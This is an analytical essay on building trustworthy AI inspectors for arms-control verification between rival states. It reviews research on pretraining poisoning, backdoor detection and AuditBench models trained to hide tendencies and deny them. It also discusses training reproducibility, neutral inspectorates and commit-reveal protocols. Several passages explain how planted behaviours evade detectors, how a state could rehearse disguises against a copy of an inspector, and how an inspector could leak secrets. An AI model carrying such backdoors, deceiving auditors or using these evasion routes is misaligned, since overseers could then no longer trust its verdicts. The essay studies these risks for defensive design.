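In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment to that date on poisoning in pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a huge body of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The planted behaviour, writing gibberish when a trigger appeared, was harmless.

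Planting the behaviour with 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The number of documents also mattered more than their share when the researchers tested another harmless behaviour, a switch from English to German, on a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

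A joint team would have little chance of finding so few documents by reading samples. Suppose the agreed collection contains 200 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and reviewers read 100,000 chosen at random. The sample would have about a 12% chance of including even one poisoned document, and the reviewers would still have to recognise it. Software can search the whole collection and would probably catch gibberish, but a fluent and relevant document is harder to detect. Souly and colleagues also point to earlier work in which a model learned to respond to prompts that never appeared in its training data. In that case, a filter would have no trigger to find.

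Anthropic stresses in its own summary that the study used simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the plants survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In their language-switching test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the plant. A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a more harmful plant survived later training on clean data in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The plant grew stronger with model size and did not show up in ordinary capability tests. Neither study involved a model that gives compliance verdicts, but together they make it hard to argue that a large enough clean dataset would dilute a plant until it no longer mattered.

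### How well examiners find plants

A state has only one joint inspector to examine, so a detection method that works on most models may still fail on that one. The clearest success rate is for a scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with planted fixed responses, missing about one in eight, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five.

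The scanner relies on the fact that compromised models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the behaviour. With suitable prompts, such a model repeats fragments of them, often including the trigger. The scanner then tests which fragments change the model's behaviour, partly by looking for a sudden drop in the randomness of its output. Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters, found that it works best when the planted response is always the same, and recommends using it alongside other defences. A planted verdict of "compliant" is always the same, which should help. However, the output of an inspector that chooses among three words already has little randomness, so a drop may be harder to notice.

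Hughes and colleagues gave their examiners the weights and told them what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but gave them no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that use optimisation to search for inputs never recovered a trigger. Trying a long list of candidate triggers worked wherever the planted behaviour was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list with about 24,000 random ones. State B would not have that help. Some compromised models were also unusually easy to persuade to break their rules in general, which is a useful warning sign even when nobody finds the trigger.

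An examiner who has a clean model for comparison can do better. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a public model to imitate the internal activity of a suspect model on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. The method ranks topics by how suspicious they are, and a perfect ranking scores 1. It scored around 0.9 for two planted behaviours, compared with 0.31 for a random order. For another, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. A planted behaviour designed to evade the method could not evade it without becoming weaker. The method does not give a yes or no, so the examiner still has to read the top of the list and decide whether anything is wrong. It also needs a public model that both rivals believe is clean. Most of the tests used models of about 7 billion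 parameters.

The hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) are the closest to what rivals would fear. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it named the right tendency in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their tendency by reading descriptions of it. The gain largely disappeared on models that had learned from examples and then had the toughest training against confessing. A run counts as a success if any of the ten guesses is right, so the score doesn't measure how often an investigator would accuse a model with no hidden tendency.

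Researchers planted nearly all of these hidden behaviours for study. An intelligence service would presumably test its own against every published detector before using it, so State B's detection rate would probably be lower.

State B might also try to disable planted behaviour without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that runs each input several times with random noise added and averages the answers, so that a tiny alteration can no longer change the verdict. It fails if the attacker makes larger alterations than the defender planned for, and noise in a log or a piece of code may destroy the evidence. Another option is to monitor the inspector's internal activity during real inspections. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple monitors separated normal from planted behaviour almost perfectly in controlled tests, even when their designers had not used the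 trigger. Such a monitor would help only if both states let it run on secret files.

### Rebuilding the inspector to check it

Two states that build a model together can also repeat parts of the work and compare results. This can expose tampering that no examination of the finished model would find, although different kinds of repetition expose different kinds of tampering.

Training from scratch on agreed data avoids any hidden behaviour planted in an existing model, though it doesn't reveal whether there was any. It doesn't protect against poisoned documents in the agreed data. The builders may not be to blame for those, because a third country or a criminal could have put them on the public web years earlier.

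Repeating the training run on each side's machines exposes only what one state did alone, such as adding data or editing the weights afterwards. It would miss a flaw in the common code or random numbers that State A chose, just as it misses poisoned data that both states approved. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly argue that a company's mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training is worth little unless the customer also knows where the random numbers came from.

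A coin-flipping protocol solves that part. State A picks a number and gives State B a cryptographic commitment to it. State B then announces its own number, State A reveals the first one, and the two numbers are added together. Neither state can steer the sum, because each had to fix its number before learning the other's. A public formula then expands the sum into all the random numbers that training needs. The states also have to trust this formula. Dual_EC_DRBG, one of the two standards that the NSA supposedly weakened, was a formula for this purpose.

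Rounding differences between the two runs are a bigger practical obstacle. If the states accept small differences between the finished models, a planted behaviour might go unnoticed among them. They could instead save the model at short intervals during the run. Each state would then rerun a segment from the same saved version, which gives the differences less time to build up. Exact matches are easiest on identical chips, but then both states are exposed to anything the chip's maker built into them.

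Code planted in the build tools needs a different comparison. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained that reading a program's source code is not enough, because a compromised compiler can insert a backdoor into a program whose source is clean. It can also pass this ability on to new versions of itself, so that the compiler's own source code looks clean too. David Wheeler later answered with a test called diverse double-compiling. The examiner compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final program should match it bit for bit. The unrelated compiler may have faults, as long as it does not contain the same planted code.

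Rivals are well suited to run this test because State A's compilers and State B's are unlikely to contain the same backdoor. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar check for hardware, in which two processors from opposing blocs do the same work and the device locks if their outputs differ. Both blocs still have to trust the part that compares the outputs. For an AI inspector, comparing toolchains would expose a backdoor in one side's compiler, software libraries or chips, unless both sides got that component from the same supplier.

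Wheeler's test shows that a program matches its source code, which is useful because people can read source code. A trained model's closest equivalent is its training data, which nobody can read in full. None of the three kinds of repetition would therefore reveal a poisoned document that both states had approved. The states would have to rely on filtering the data and examining the finished model.

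### When one state has the better model

Most of these checks require both states to have enough chips and experts. If State A is well ahead, the quickest way to build a capable inspector is to start from one of State A's models. Like Hughes and colleagues' examiners, State B would then have the weights but no training data, no clean version for comparison and no certainty that there is anything to find. It could ask for the data and the training records, but State A would probably regard these as among its most valuable secrets.

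If State A did agree, State B would not have to repeat the whole run. Suppose the run has 1,000 recorded segments and State B reruns 50 of them, chosen at random after the run ends. State B would have a 5% chance of catching tampering in a single segment, and about a 93% chance of catching it if 50 segments were altered. The reruns would take a twentieth of the computing used for the original training, but State B would learn nothing about the data from them.

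A lack of experts is harder to make up for. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that verified training, if it works at all, will work when the other party supplies only computing power. They think a partner that also supplies the expertise is considerably harder to check. The rule that builders must justify every choice is also weaker without experts, because State B's engineers need to know enough to recognise a bad justification.

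The arrangement also carries risks for State A, because once State B holds the weights, it can copy the model, study it and adapt it for its own military. State A would therefore have good reason to offer an older model. Even a model with no planted behaviour would favour State A, which may have spent years learning where the model makes mistakes and could exploit them.

If neither state will accept the other's model, they have to train their own from scratch, and the computing needed to do this twice limits the model's size. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training text. A model the size of the largest in the 2025 poisoning study, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, needs about 2 × 10²² calculations. One thousand chips that each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would finish in about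 14 hours. A hypothetical frontier model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 6,000 times as many calculations, which would take the same chips more than nine years. Two governments could easily repeat the small run, but they could repeat the large one only if both had computing power on the scale of a leading AI company.

The small model would be good enough for some tasks, such as comparing declared chip-hours with logs, but much less useful for deciding whether a frontier system had learned to choose targets on its own. The investigator in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is newer than the Llama model that most of the work examined. Even with the best tool, Haiku failed in 42% of runs. A joint inspector might be older and weaker than the systems it had to judge.

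That weakness would hurt State B more than State A. An inspector that could understand State B's models might be unable to understand State A's, so State A would get useful verdicts about its rival while State B would often get "undetermined" or, worse, a confident but wrong verdict. State A would lose little by insisting on a model that both sides could rebuild.

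## An inspector run by a neutral body

Two rivals that cannot build an inspector together as equals could give the job to a body that belongs to neither. That body would hire the staff, obtain an AI model, examine all 400 workloads a year and report its verdicts to both governments. State B would no longer depend on State A's engineers, but both states would depend on the body, and either could try to control its findings through its staff, its funding or the company that supplies its model.

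### How often states have used outside inspectors

Two states that sign an arms agreement have nearly always inspected each other rather than use a neutral body. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses a database at Uppsala University in Sweden to compare 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the other party 95% of the time and inspectors from an institution 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. The article doesn't give the counts, but 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones would produce these percentages and the total of 99. If those are the counts, the database contains only three bilateral precedents for a neutral body.

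Andersson Sundén and colleagues give two reasons for the pattern. First, two states can manage mutual inspections, but hundreds cannot easily coordinate them. Second, governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. Two rivals do not have the coordination problem, so they would pay for a neutral body only if they expected other governments, and perhaps each other, to believe its findings more readily than a rival's.

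The counts cannot show whether neutral inspectors do better. They record what each treaty provides for, not how much cheating anyone caught or missed. A mechanism that nobody has used counts as much as one in daily use. For example, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none ever has. The average treaty also contributed three mechanisms, so the 99 mechanisms reflect fewer than 99 separate decisions.

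### Mandate, staff and money

A state could weaken the inspector before it is set up by narrowing its mandate, the document that sets out what it may examine. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that in talks on conventional arms China was always careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. An AI agreement would allow similar tactics. If the mandate covers only data centres with at least 10,000 chips, a state can put its military work in data centres with 9,000, which the inspector would have no right to examine.

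The mandate must also specify who approves new versions of the inspector. If both states must approve them, either can block an update, as in a joint build. If the body's director can approve them without the states, the choice of director matters much more.

Governments have fought over directors before. In April 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to remove its director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. The United States had demanded the vote and accused Bustani of mismanagement. He said it wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have complicated the case for war. The motive is still disputed, but in 2003, after the OPCW had a new director-general, the tribunal that hears its staff cases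 ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded Bustani damages.

Hiring engineers may be harder than hiring a director. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior machine-learning engineers working on frontier models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Thirty engineers at the bottom of that range would cost $15 million a year. A body that paid its usual salaries would probably attract people who were early in their careers or hoped to work next for a company they were dealing with. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years and already loses expertise as a result. Such a limit keeps officials from becoming too comfortable in their posts, but it also means they all have to think about their next job.

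Governments could lend the body their own experts, who might then have two employers. Delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) faced a similar problem in August 2026 when they discussed a proposed panel of scientific advisers. They had long agreed that the advisers should act as individuals. But according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), they could not settle what should happen to an adviser who hid a conflict of interest, or whether the government that nominated them should share the blame.

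Funding gives a state a slower way to control the body. If State A pays 60% of the budget and withholds its share for a year, the body may lose most of its staff even if no one has interfered with its verdicts. The rivals could each pay half, as Argentina and Brazil do for the agency that inspects their nuclear plants, but either could then stop half the work. Outside donors would make the body less dependent on the rivals, but governments sometimes oppose such funding. At the August talks, the United States objected to letting anyone other than member states pay into a proposed assistance fund, while every other delegation that spoke on the point favoured a wider pool of donors.

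### Who supplies the model

A neutral body can hire a director from Brazil and put its offices in Vienna, but the strongest AI models come from companies in the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to inspect. Whichever company supplied its model, one of those two governments would have power over that company. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. American law lets the government restrict what companies export and secretly demand some kinds of data from them.

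The supplier's own power depends on how it delivers the model. If the model stayed on the supplier's servers, the body would have to send the supplier the rivals' military files, and the supplier could change the model or cut off access at any time. Running a copy of the weights on the body's own machines avoids both problems. The supplier could still have planted hidden behaviour in that copy, though, and the body would need the supplier again once the model went out of date.

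The International Criminal Court, another international body that relies on American technology, has already had reason to worry about losing access to it. The Trump administration imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and in May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. What happened to the account is disputed, and Microsoft said that it had never stopped providing services to the court. That autumn, according to the German newspaper Handelsblatt, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. An inspectorate would find it harder to replace a frontier model than a court would to replace its office software.

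State A, the supplier's government, could also get a private copy of the inspector from its company and test disguises on it. Suppose the inspector misses 5% of banned workloads. If State A disguises one banned job in 100 ways, and each disguise has a 5% chance of passing, about five should pass, and State A would know which ones before submitting anything. State B, without a copy, would face a 95% chance of exposure when it submitted its job.

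An open-weight model, which anyone can download, would put the rivals on a more equal footing. No supplier could withdraw it, and both states could examine it, although developers of such models rarely publish all the training data. But both could also practise deceiving it. The body could retrain the model on cases of its own and keep the new version secret from both states. That would make the practice less useful, but neither state could then authenticate the version used to inspect it.

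A supplier in a third country may not be neutral either. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, some of which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company and had it sell many customers machines whose encryption they could break. Most customers never found out, even though they had the rigged machines in their own buildings for decades. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the operation in February 2020, drawing on an internal CIA history, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed later that year that foreign intelligence services had owned the company.

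Training its own model would free the body from model suppliers, but it would be expensive. The hypothetical frontier model described earlier, with 1 trillion parameters, would take about 83 million chip-hours to train. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, one run would cost about $170 million, excluding salaries and failed attempts. The OPCW's entire annual budget is less than €100 million. The body would still have to buy chips, and American companies design most of the leading ones.

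A neutral body could instead train a smaller model for narrow tasks. For tasks that require a frontier model, it would have to depend on a supplier that at least one rival has reason to distrust.

### The American proposal for biological weapons

The United States has proposed something close to a neutral AI inspector for biological weapons. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001 and had avoided the subject since. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the government released no document to explain it. Trump hoped that the UN could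 "play a constructive role", but he did not say who would build or run the system.

Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). Fluegel suggests that the chance to export American AI might keep the administration interested. But a system meant for everyone to trust would then run on technology from one of the states under inspection. Fluegel also reports that no BWC expert expects AI to close the verification gap alone, and that some increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon.

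American officials returned to the subject at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed uses for AI that included helping governments fill in their annual declarations, flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He said that AI could "possibly" support later verification measures, but he did not mention it in his last paragraph, which was about verification itself. A campaigner asked how to ensure that AI verification worked and how to keep people's confidence in it. The Trench reports that the speakers sidestepped the questions. The United States submitted no working paper on the system to that month's talks.

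Negotiations on the convention have since gone ahead without it. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the member states had agreed that a new working group on compliance and verification should begin after a conference in 2027. The United States wanted that group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and oblige states to destroy any they have, while many others wanted a wider scope. In August the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding". CBW Events' account of the August session mentions AI only as a tool for designing viruses.

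The talks work by consensus, so one government can hold up the others. By the end of August, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, but any delegate can withdraw that agreement if the whole text fails. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that five negotiating days were left, and the final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026.

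Lewis thinks the UN is the wrong place to start talks on AI, because every additional participant makes agreement harder. The BWC's record supports him. In December 2025, Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which ended after a day. Two rivals could avoid this by setting up a small body that answered only to them, but it would have fewer independent members to protect it from either one.

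### A data centre on neutral ground

A neutral body would be easier to trust if it could not read the files or alter the inspector. Harack and colleagues propose a shared "mutually verified" data centre that would come close to this, and they consider putting it on neutral ground.

Suppose the rivals choose Switzerland. Both send engineers to check the building, the chips and the software, and both record a commitment to the approved inspector. State A sends its encrypted files there, and only the verdict comes out. The neutral body guards the building and keeps the machines running. If its director secretly loaded a different inspector, it would not match the commitment, and both states would know.

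The facility's location matters because the host country could cut the power, send in soldiers or arrest the staff. If the facility were in State A, State B would have to worry about this. If it were in Switzerland, both states would have to worry, because Switzerland has less reason to interfere but could come under pressure from either. State A would also have to send its military files abroad, even if only in encrypted form, so its generals might prefer a jointly guarded facility at home.

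The arrangement protects against a dishonest operator better than against a bad model. If the approved inspector contains planted behaviour, the data centre will run it exactly as approved. The inspector also cannot examine files that never arrive, so the body still needs the right to enter State A's data centres and check that the job-recording hardware is in place and working.

Setting up the facility may be the easiest part to verify. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources for a common purpose, because a shared institution normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses their contributions. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries set up in the early 1950s, as a case where this worked even though security was at stake. The rivals could therefore check how the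 facility uses their shared chips and money years before they could verify each other's military computations.

### What outside evaluators could examine in 2026

Outside evaluators already test commercial AI models, mostly because the companies let them. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release under voluntary agreements. Companies have given both bodies internal documents and versions of models with some safeguards removed. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, and OpenAI let it read the model's written reasoning. But OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

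Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had powers under the EU's AI Act to demand access to general-purpose AI models, including their source code, to appoint independent experts to evaluate them, and to fine companies that refuse access. A neutral inspectorate would need similar powers, but the Commission can use them because the companies want to sell in Europe. No one has comparable market leverage over a foreign ministry of defence, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

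Military systems are also harder to examine in practice. A company can let an evaluator test its model over the internet, but a military model may run on an isolated network and have been further trained on intelligence that only the state's own cleared citizens may read. The test results could also show a rival what the model fails to recognise. Militaries have less incentive to allow testing, because they gain little from proving to an enemy what a weapon cannot do, whereas a company can use a good evaluation to reassure its customers. In any case, China would not see the two government institutes as neutral, since Britain and the United States are close allies.

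Evaluators mostly measure what a model can do. The agreement in the example bans a kind of training, so the body would also need logs and training data to establish what a state had done. Companies rarely give outside evaluators full access to either.

### American intelligence and the UN inspectors in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) is the clearest case of a state using a neutral body for its own ends. The Security Council created it in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its staff and usually kept paying them. It had no spy planes or listening equipment of its own, so it relied on UN member states, above all the United States, for much of its information.

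Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying for Washington. In January 1999 US officials, speaking anonymously, told American newspapers that intelligence officers had worked undercover on UNSCOM teams. In March The Washington Post described how one operation worked. UNSCOM's cameras at weapons-related sites sent pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to the newspaper, the American technicians who installed and maintained the system were intelligence operatives who, without telling UNSCOM, had hidden antennas in the relay stations that could pick up the Iraqi military's microwave communications.

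The use of undercover officers is well established for a secret operation, because unnamed US officials confirmed it. The account of the hidden antennas comes from the newspaper's sources. Iraq's wider claim that UNSCOM was a front for American intelligence remains an accusation. Richard Butler, who led the commission from 1997, denied that he had let the United States misuse it. UNSCOM had also run its own eavesdropping operation, with help from member states, to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons, which made it harder to separate its work from Washington's.

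None of this made UNSCOM's main findings wrong. Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and UNSCOM's experts concluded from this that it had probably produced biological weapons. In July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive biological weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion a US-led search found no significant stockpiles of banned weapons, which suggests that the inspections of the 1990s had largely succeeded. UNSCOM worked fairly well as an inspection, but one of its most powerful members could use the inspectors' access for another purpose.

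That weakness still helped end it. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and Iraq never let it back. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a new commission whose staff had to be UN employees and take no instructions from governments. Inspections resumed in November 2002, after a gap of almost four years.

An AI inspector could be exposed in the same way. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom states send to each other, and they recommend that an AI inspectorate rely mainly on continuous monitoring. UNSCOM's experience suggests that the neutral body would need its own engineers who could install the monitoring equipment and take it apart. If it had to borrow technicians from State A, State B would have good reason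 to distrust the cameras.

### Iran and the IAEA

Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows how a host can turn against a neutral body without proof that the body did anything wrong. On 12 June 2025 the agency's 35-member Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations to account for nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. An Iranian law suspending cooperation with the agency took effect on 2 July, and the agency's inspectors left two days later.

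Iranian officials accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's director-general, of preparing the ground for the attack, and Iranian media claimed that he had coordinated with Israel. No independent inquiry has confirmed either charge. The attack's timing proves little, because Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, seven months before the vote. A few days into the war, Grossi also said publicly that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon, which he is unlikely to have said if he had wanted to justify the attack.

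The agency, for its part, reported in May 2025 that Iran had collected and analysed some of the agency's highly confidential documents. If that is right, Iran had been spying on the body inspecting it. A state that obtained a neutral body's test cases or its copy of an AI inspector could use them to prepare for inspections.

Until the attack, the inspectors had done their basic job of tracking Iran's enriched uranium, closely enough for the agency to estimate that Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The bombing and then the Iranian law cut off their access. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections might resume, but Iran declared that agreement over in November, after the board passed another resolution criticizing Iran. By then the agency said it could no longer confirm where the uranium was.

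An AI inspector would also depend on access, and its host would have the same reason to withdraw that access. A list of declared data centres and their chips would help an enemy choose targets, whether or not anyone at the neutral body leaked it. The rivals could promise not to attack declared sites. India and Pakistan have had such an agreement for their nuclear facilities since 1988, and they exchange lists of those facilities every January. But a promise between State A and State B would not bind a third country, such as Israel in this case.

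### The vetoes over Syria

The UN Security Council shut down its investigation of chemical attacks in Syria after the investigators said who was responsible. The Council had created the Joint Investigative Mechanism in August 2015 to establish who had used chemical weapons in the Syrian civil war. The OPCW already had a team there, but its mandate allowed it to determine only whether they had been used. The new investigators, who worked for the UN and the OPCW, blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the armed group Islamic State for attacks with mustard gas. On 26 October 2017 they also held the government responsible for a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun that April.

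Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate on 24 October, two days before that report came out. It vetoed two more attempts on 16 and 17 November, and the investigation ended. Russia called the work unprofessional, partly because the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples collected by others. They had in fact stayed away because of the danger, so the criticism was legitimate. But the vetoes could not improve the evidence, and they prevented the same investigators from examining any later attacks.

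The OPCW's members bypassed the Security Council in June 2018, when they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks. In its first report, in April 2020, the new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. The vote succeeded because no member has a veto in the OPCW. The United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council, so if a neutral body reported to the Council on their military AI, either could block action on a finding against itself, a power Iraq never had. An agreement with only two members also has no majority that could outvote one of them.

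The body could instead send each verdict to both governments at the same time, without asking anyone's permission. Neither government could then suppress a finding, although each would still decide how to respond. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want the monitoring system to trigger an inspection when it detects unusual patterns in computing, so that no one has to make an accusation. They point out that states tend not to demand formal challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron.

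The negotiators would then argue over the trigger. In the data centre described earlier, 2.6 million of the 87.6 million chip-hours a year were unaccounted for, or about 3%, so a 2% trigger would automatically send in human inspectors. But a careful state could stay just below 2% and still leave about 1.7 million chip-hours a year unaccounted for, enough to train the 13-billion-parameter model from the poisoning experiment more than 100 times.

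## Two national inspectors that must agree

With paired national inspectors, two rival states don't need a third party, and each government gets a verdict from an AI that its own engineers built alone. But the two AIs can disagree, so the states have to decide in advance what a disagreement means.

### From evidence to verdict

Suppose State A declares that workload 137 trained a model that recognises radars. The files arrive at the shared data centre, where a program checks them against the commitments made while the job ran. Both inspectors receive identical copies. Each state also records a commitment to the whole package, so neither can later claim that its inspector saw something different.

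The inspectors run on separate, unconnected machines. Otherwise, State A's inspector could adjust its answer to match or contradict that of State B's inspector, or send State B's inspector text designed to mislead it.

Each inspector then reaches a verdict of compliant, violation or undetermined, and commits to it before learning the other's. The inspector computes the commitment string from the verdict, a long random number, the case number and the name of its state. Without the random number, State A could compute the string for each of the three possible verdicts and see which one matched State B's. If the name were left out, State A could copy State B's string, wait for State B to reveal the inputs, and then present the same inputs as its own. An inspector could also use the random number to smuggle secrets out of the building, so State B should have to fix the number before its inspector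 reads any files.

Once each state holds the other's string, both reveal their verdicts and random numbers. Each can then recompute the other's string and confirm that the verdict has not changed.

If State B announced its verdict first, State A could answer "compliant" whenever State B had found a violation, and occasionally answer "violation" when State B had found none. Where a finding requires two accusations, these confessions would have no consequences for State A and would make its inspector look impartial. If State A has to commit to its verdict before seeing State B's, any false confession might coincide with a real accusation from State B. The record of matches and mismatches over several hundred workloads then becomes useful evidence about both inspectors.

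A state can commit to a dishonest verdict. State A can build an inspector that passes all of State A's workloads and commits to that verdict every time. An official could also read a verdict and replace it before the commitment goes out, so the machine should send the commitment automatically, before anyone sees the verdict.

### Two meanings of "must agree"

"Must agree" can mean that the states declare a violation only if both inspectors find one (an agree-to-accuse rule), or that they declare compliance only if both inspectors find it (an agree-to-clear rule).

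Suppose State B's inspector returns "violation" because it finds a routine in the code of workload 137 that rewards the model for striking a simulated target before an operator responds. State A's inspector finds the same routine but returns "compliant" because it concludes from the logs that the workload never ran it.

Under the agree-to-accuse rule, this counts as no violation, and State A can use the model. State A's inspector may be right, or its builders may have made sure it would never accuse State A. Either way, State A has as much power over findings against itself as Russia's vetoes gave Syria. State B's government still knows what its own inspector found. It can protest or leave the agreement, but it has no shared finding to show anyone else.

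Under the agree-to-clear rule, workload 137 remains uncleared. If State A may not use a model without clearance, it loses the use of a model that may be legal. State B can block all 200 of State A's workloads this way by having its inspector answer "undetermined" every time, and State A can retaliate by doing the same to State B's 200.

| State A's inspector | State B's inspector | Agree-to-accuse rule | Agree-to-clear rule |
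|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Violation | Violation declared | Not cleared |
| Compliant | Compliant | No violation declared | Cleared |
| Compliant | Violation | No violation declared | Not cleared |
| Violation | Compliant | No violation declared | Not cleared |
| Undetermined from at least one inspector | | No violation declared | Not cleared |

The last row covers five of the nine possible pairs of verdicts, so in seven pairs one rule favours the host and the other favours its rival. The choice of rule also affects how many violations the states miss and how many false alarms they raise. An agreement could adopt both rules, so that two accusations count as a violation, two clearances count as compliance, and the other seven pairs are open disputes. The states would then have to decide how to settle open disputes.

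### Who gains from delay

If State A is allowed to use the model while the dispute over workload 137 is open, it gains from delay and has a reason to ask for another round of tests. Daley warns that detecting a prohibited training run after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning. If State A is not allowed to use the model, State B gains from delay because its rival has one model fewer, even if State B privately thinks the workload was innocent.

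A deadline helps only if its default outcome gives the right state a reason to hurry. In an invented example, State A loses 1 point for each day it cannot use the model. A visit by State B's human inspectors would settle the matter on the tenth day but expose secrets worth 30 points. After 60 days without a settlement, the workload counts as compliant.

If State A can use the model in the meantime, it loses nothing by refusing the visit, so it refuses. If it cannot, it loses 60 points by refusing and 40 by accepting, so an innocent State A accepts. But with a 30-day deadline, it would lose only 30 points by refusing, so even an innocent State A would refuse. A guilty State A would probably refuse under either deadline because the visit would expose it, and it would then get its clearance when the deadline passed.

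Making "violation" the default would deal with the guilty host, but State B could then request no visit, let the deadline pass and have the workload ruled a violation. It would be better for the default to depend on what each state did. The workload would count as a violation if State A refused a visit the agreement permits, and as compliant if State B never requested one or visited and found nothing. State B could still request a visit it knew State A's generals would never allow, so the states would have to define in the agreement what a visit may include.

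State B could also dispute every workload. A 60-day hold on each of 200 workloads would add up to 12,000 days of suspended use a year. Limiting State B to ten holds a year would cut that to 600 days, although State B would then have to choose its disputes carefully.

The IAEA has something close to a default against the uncooperative host. As Baker explains, it can report a state to the UN Security Council when it cannot verify that the state is complying, even without proof that material has gone into weapons. In practice, it seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. For 2021, it reported that its checks for undeclared material and activities were still going on in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted its more intrusive inspections, so an unfinished check is not much of a warning.

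### When one state stops early

The last step of commit-and-reveal has a weakness, because one state has to reveal first. If State B goes first, State A knows both verdicts while State B knows only its own. State A could then announce that its machine has broken down.

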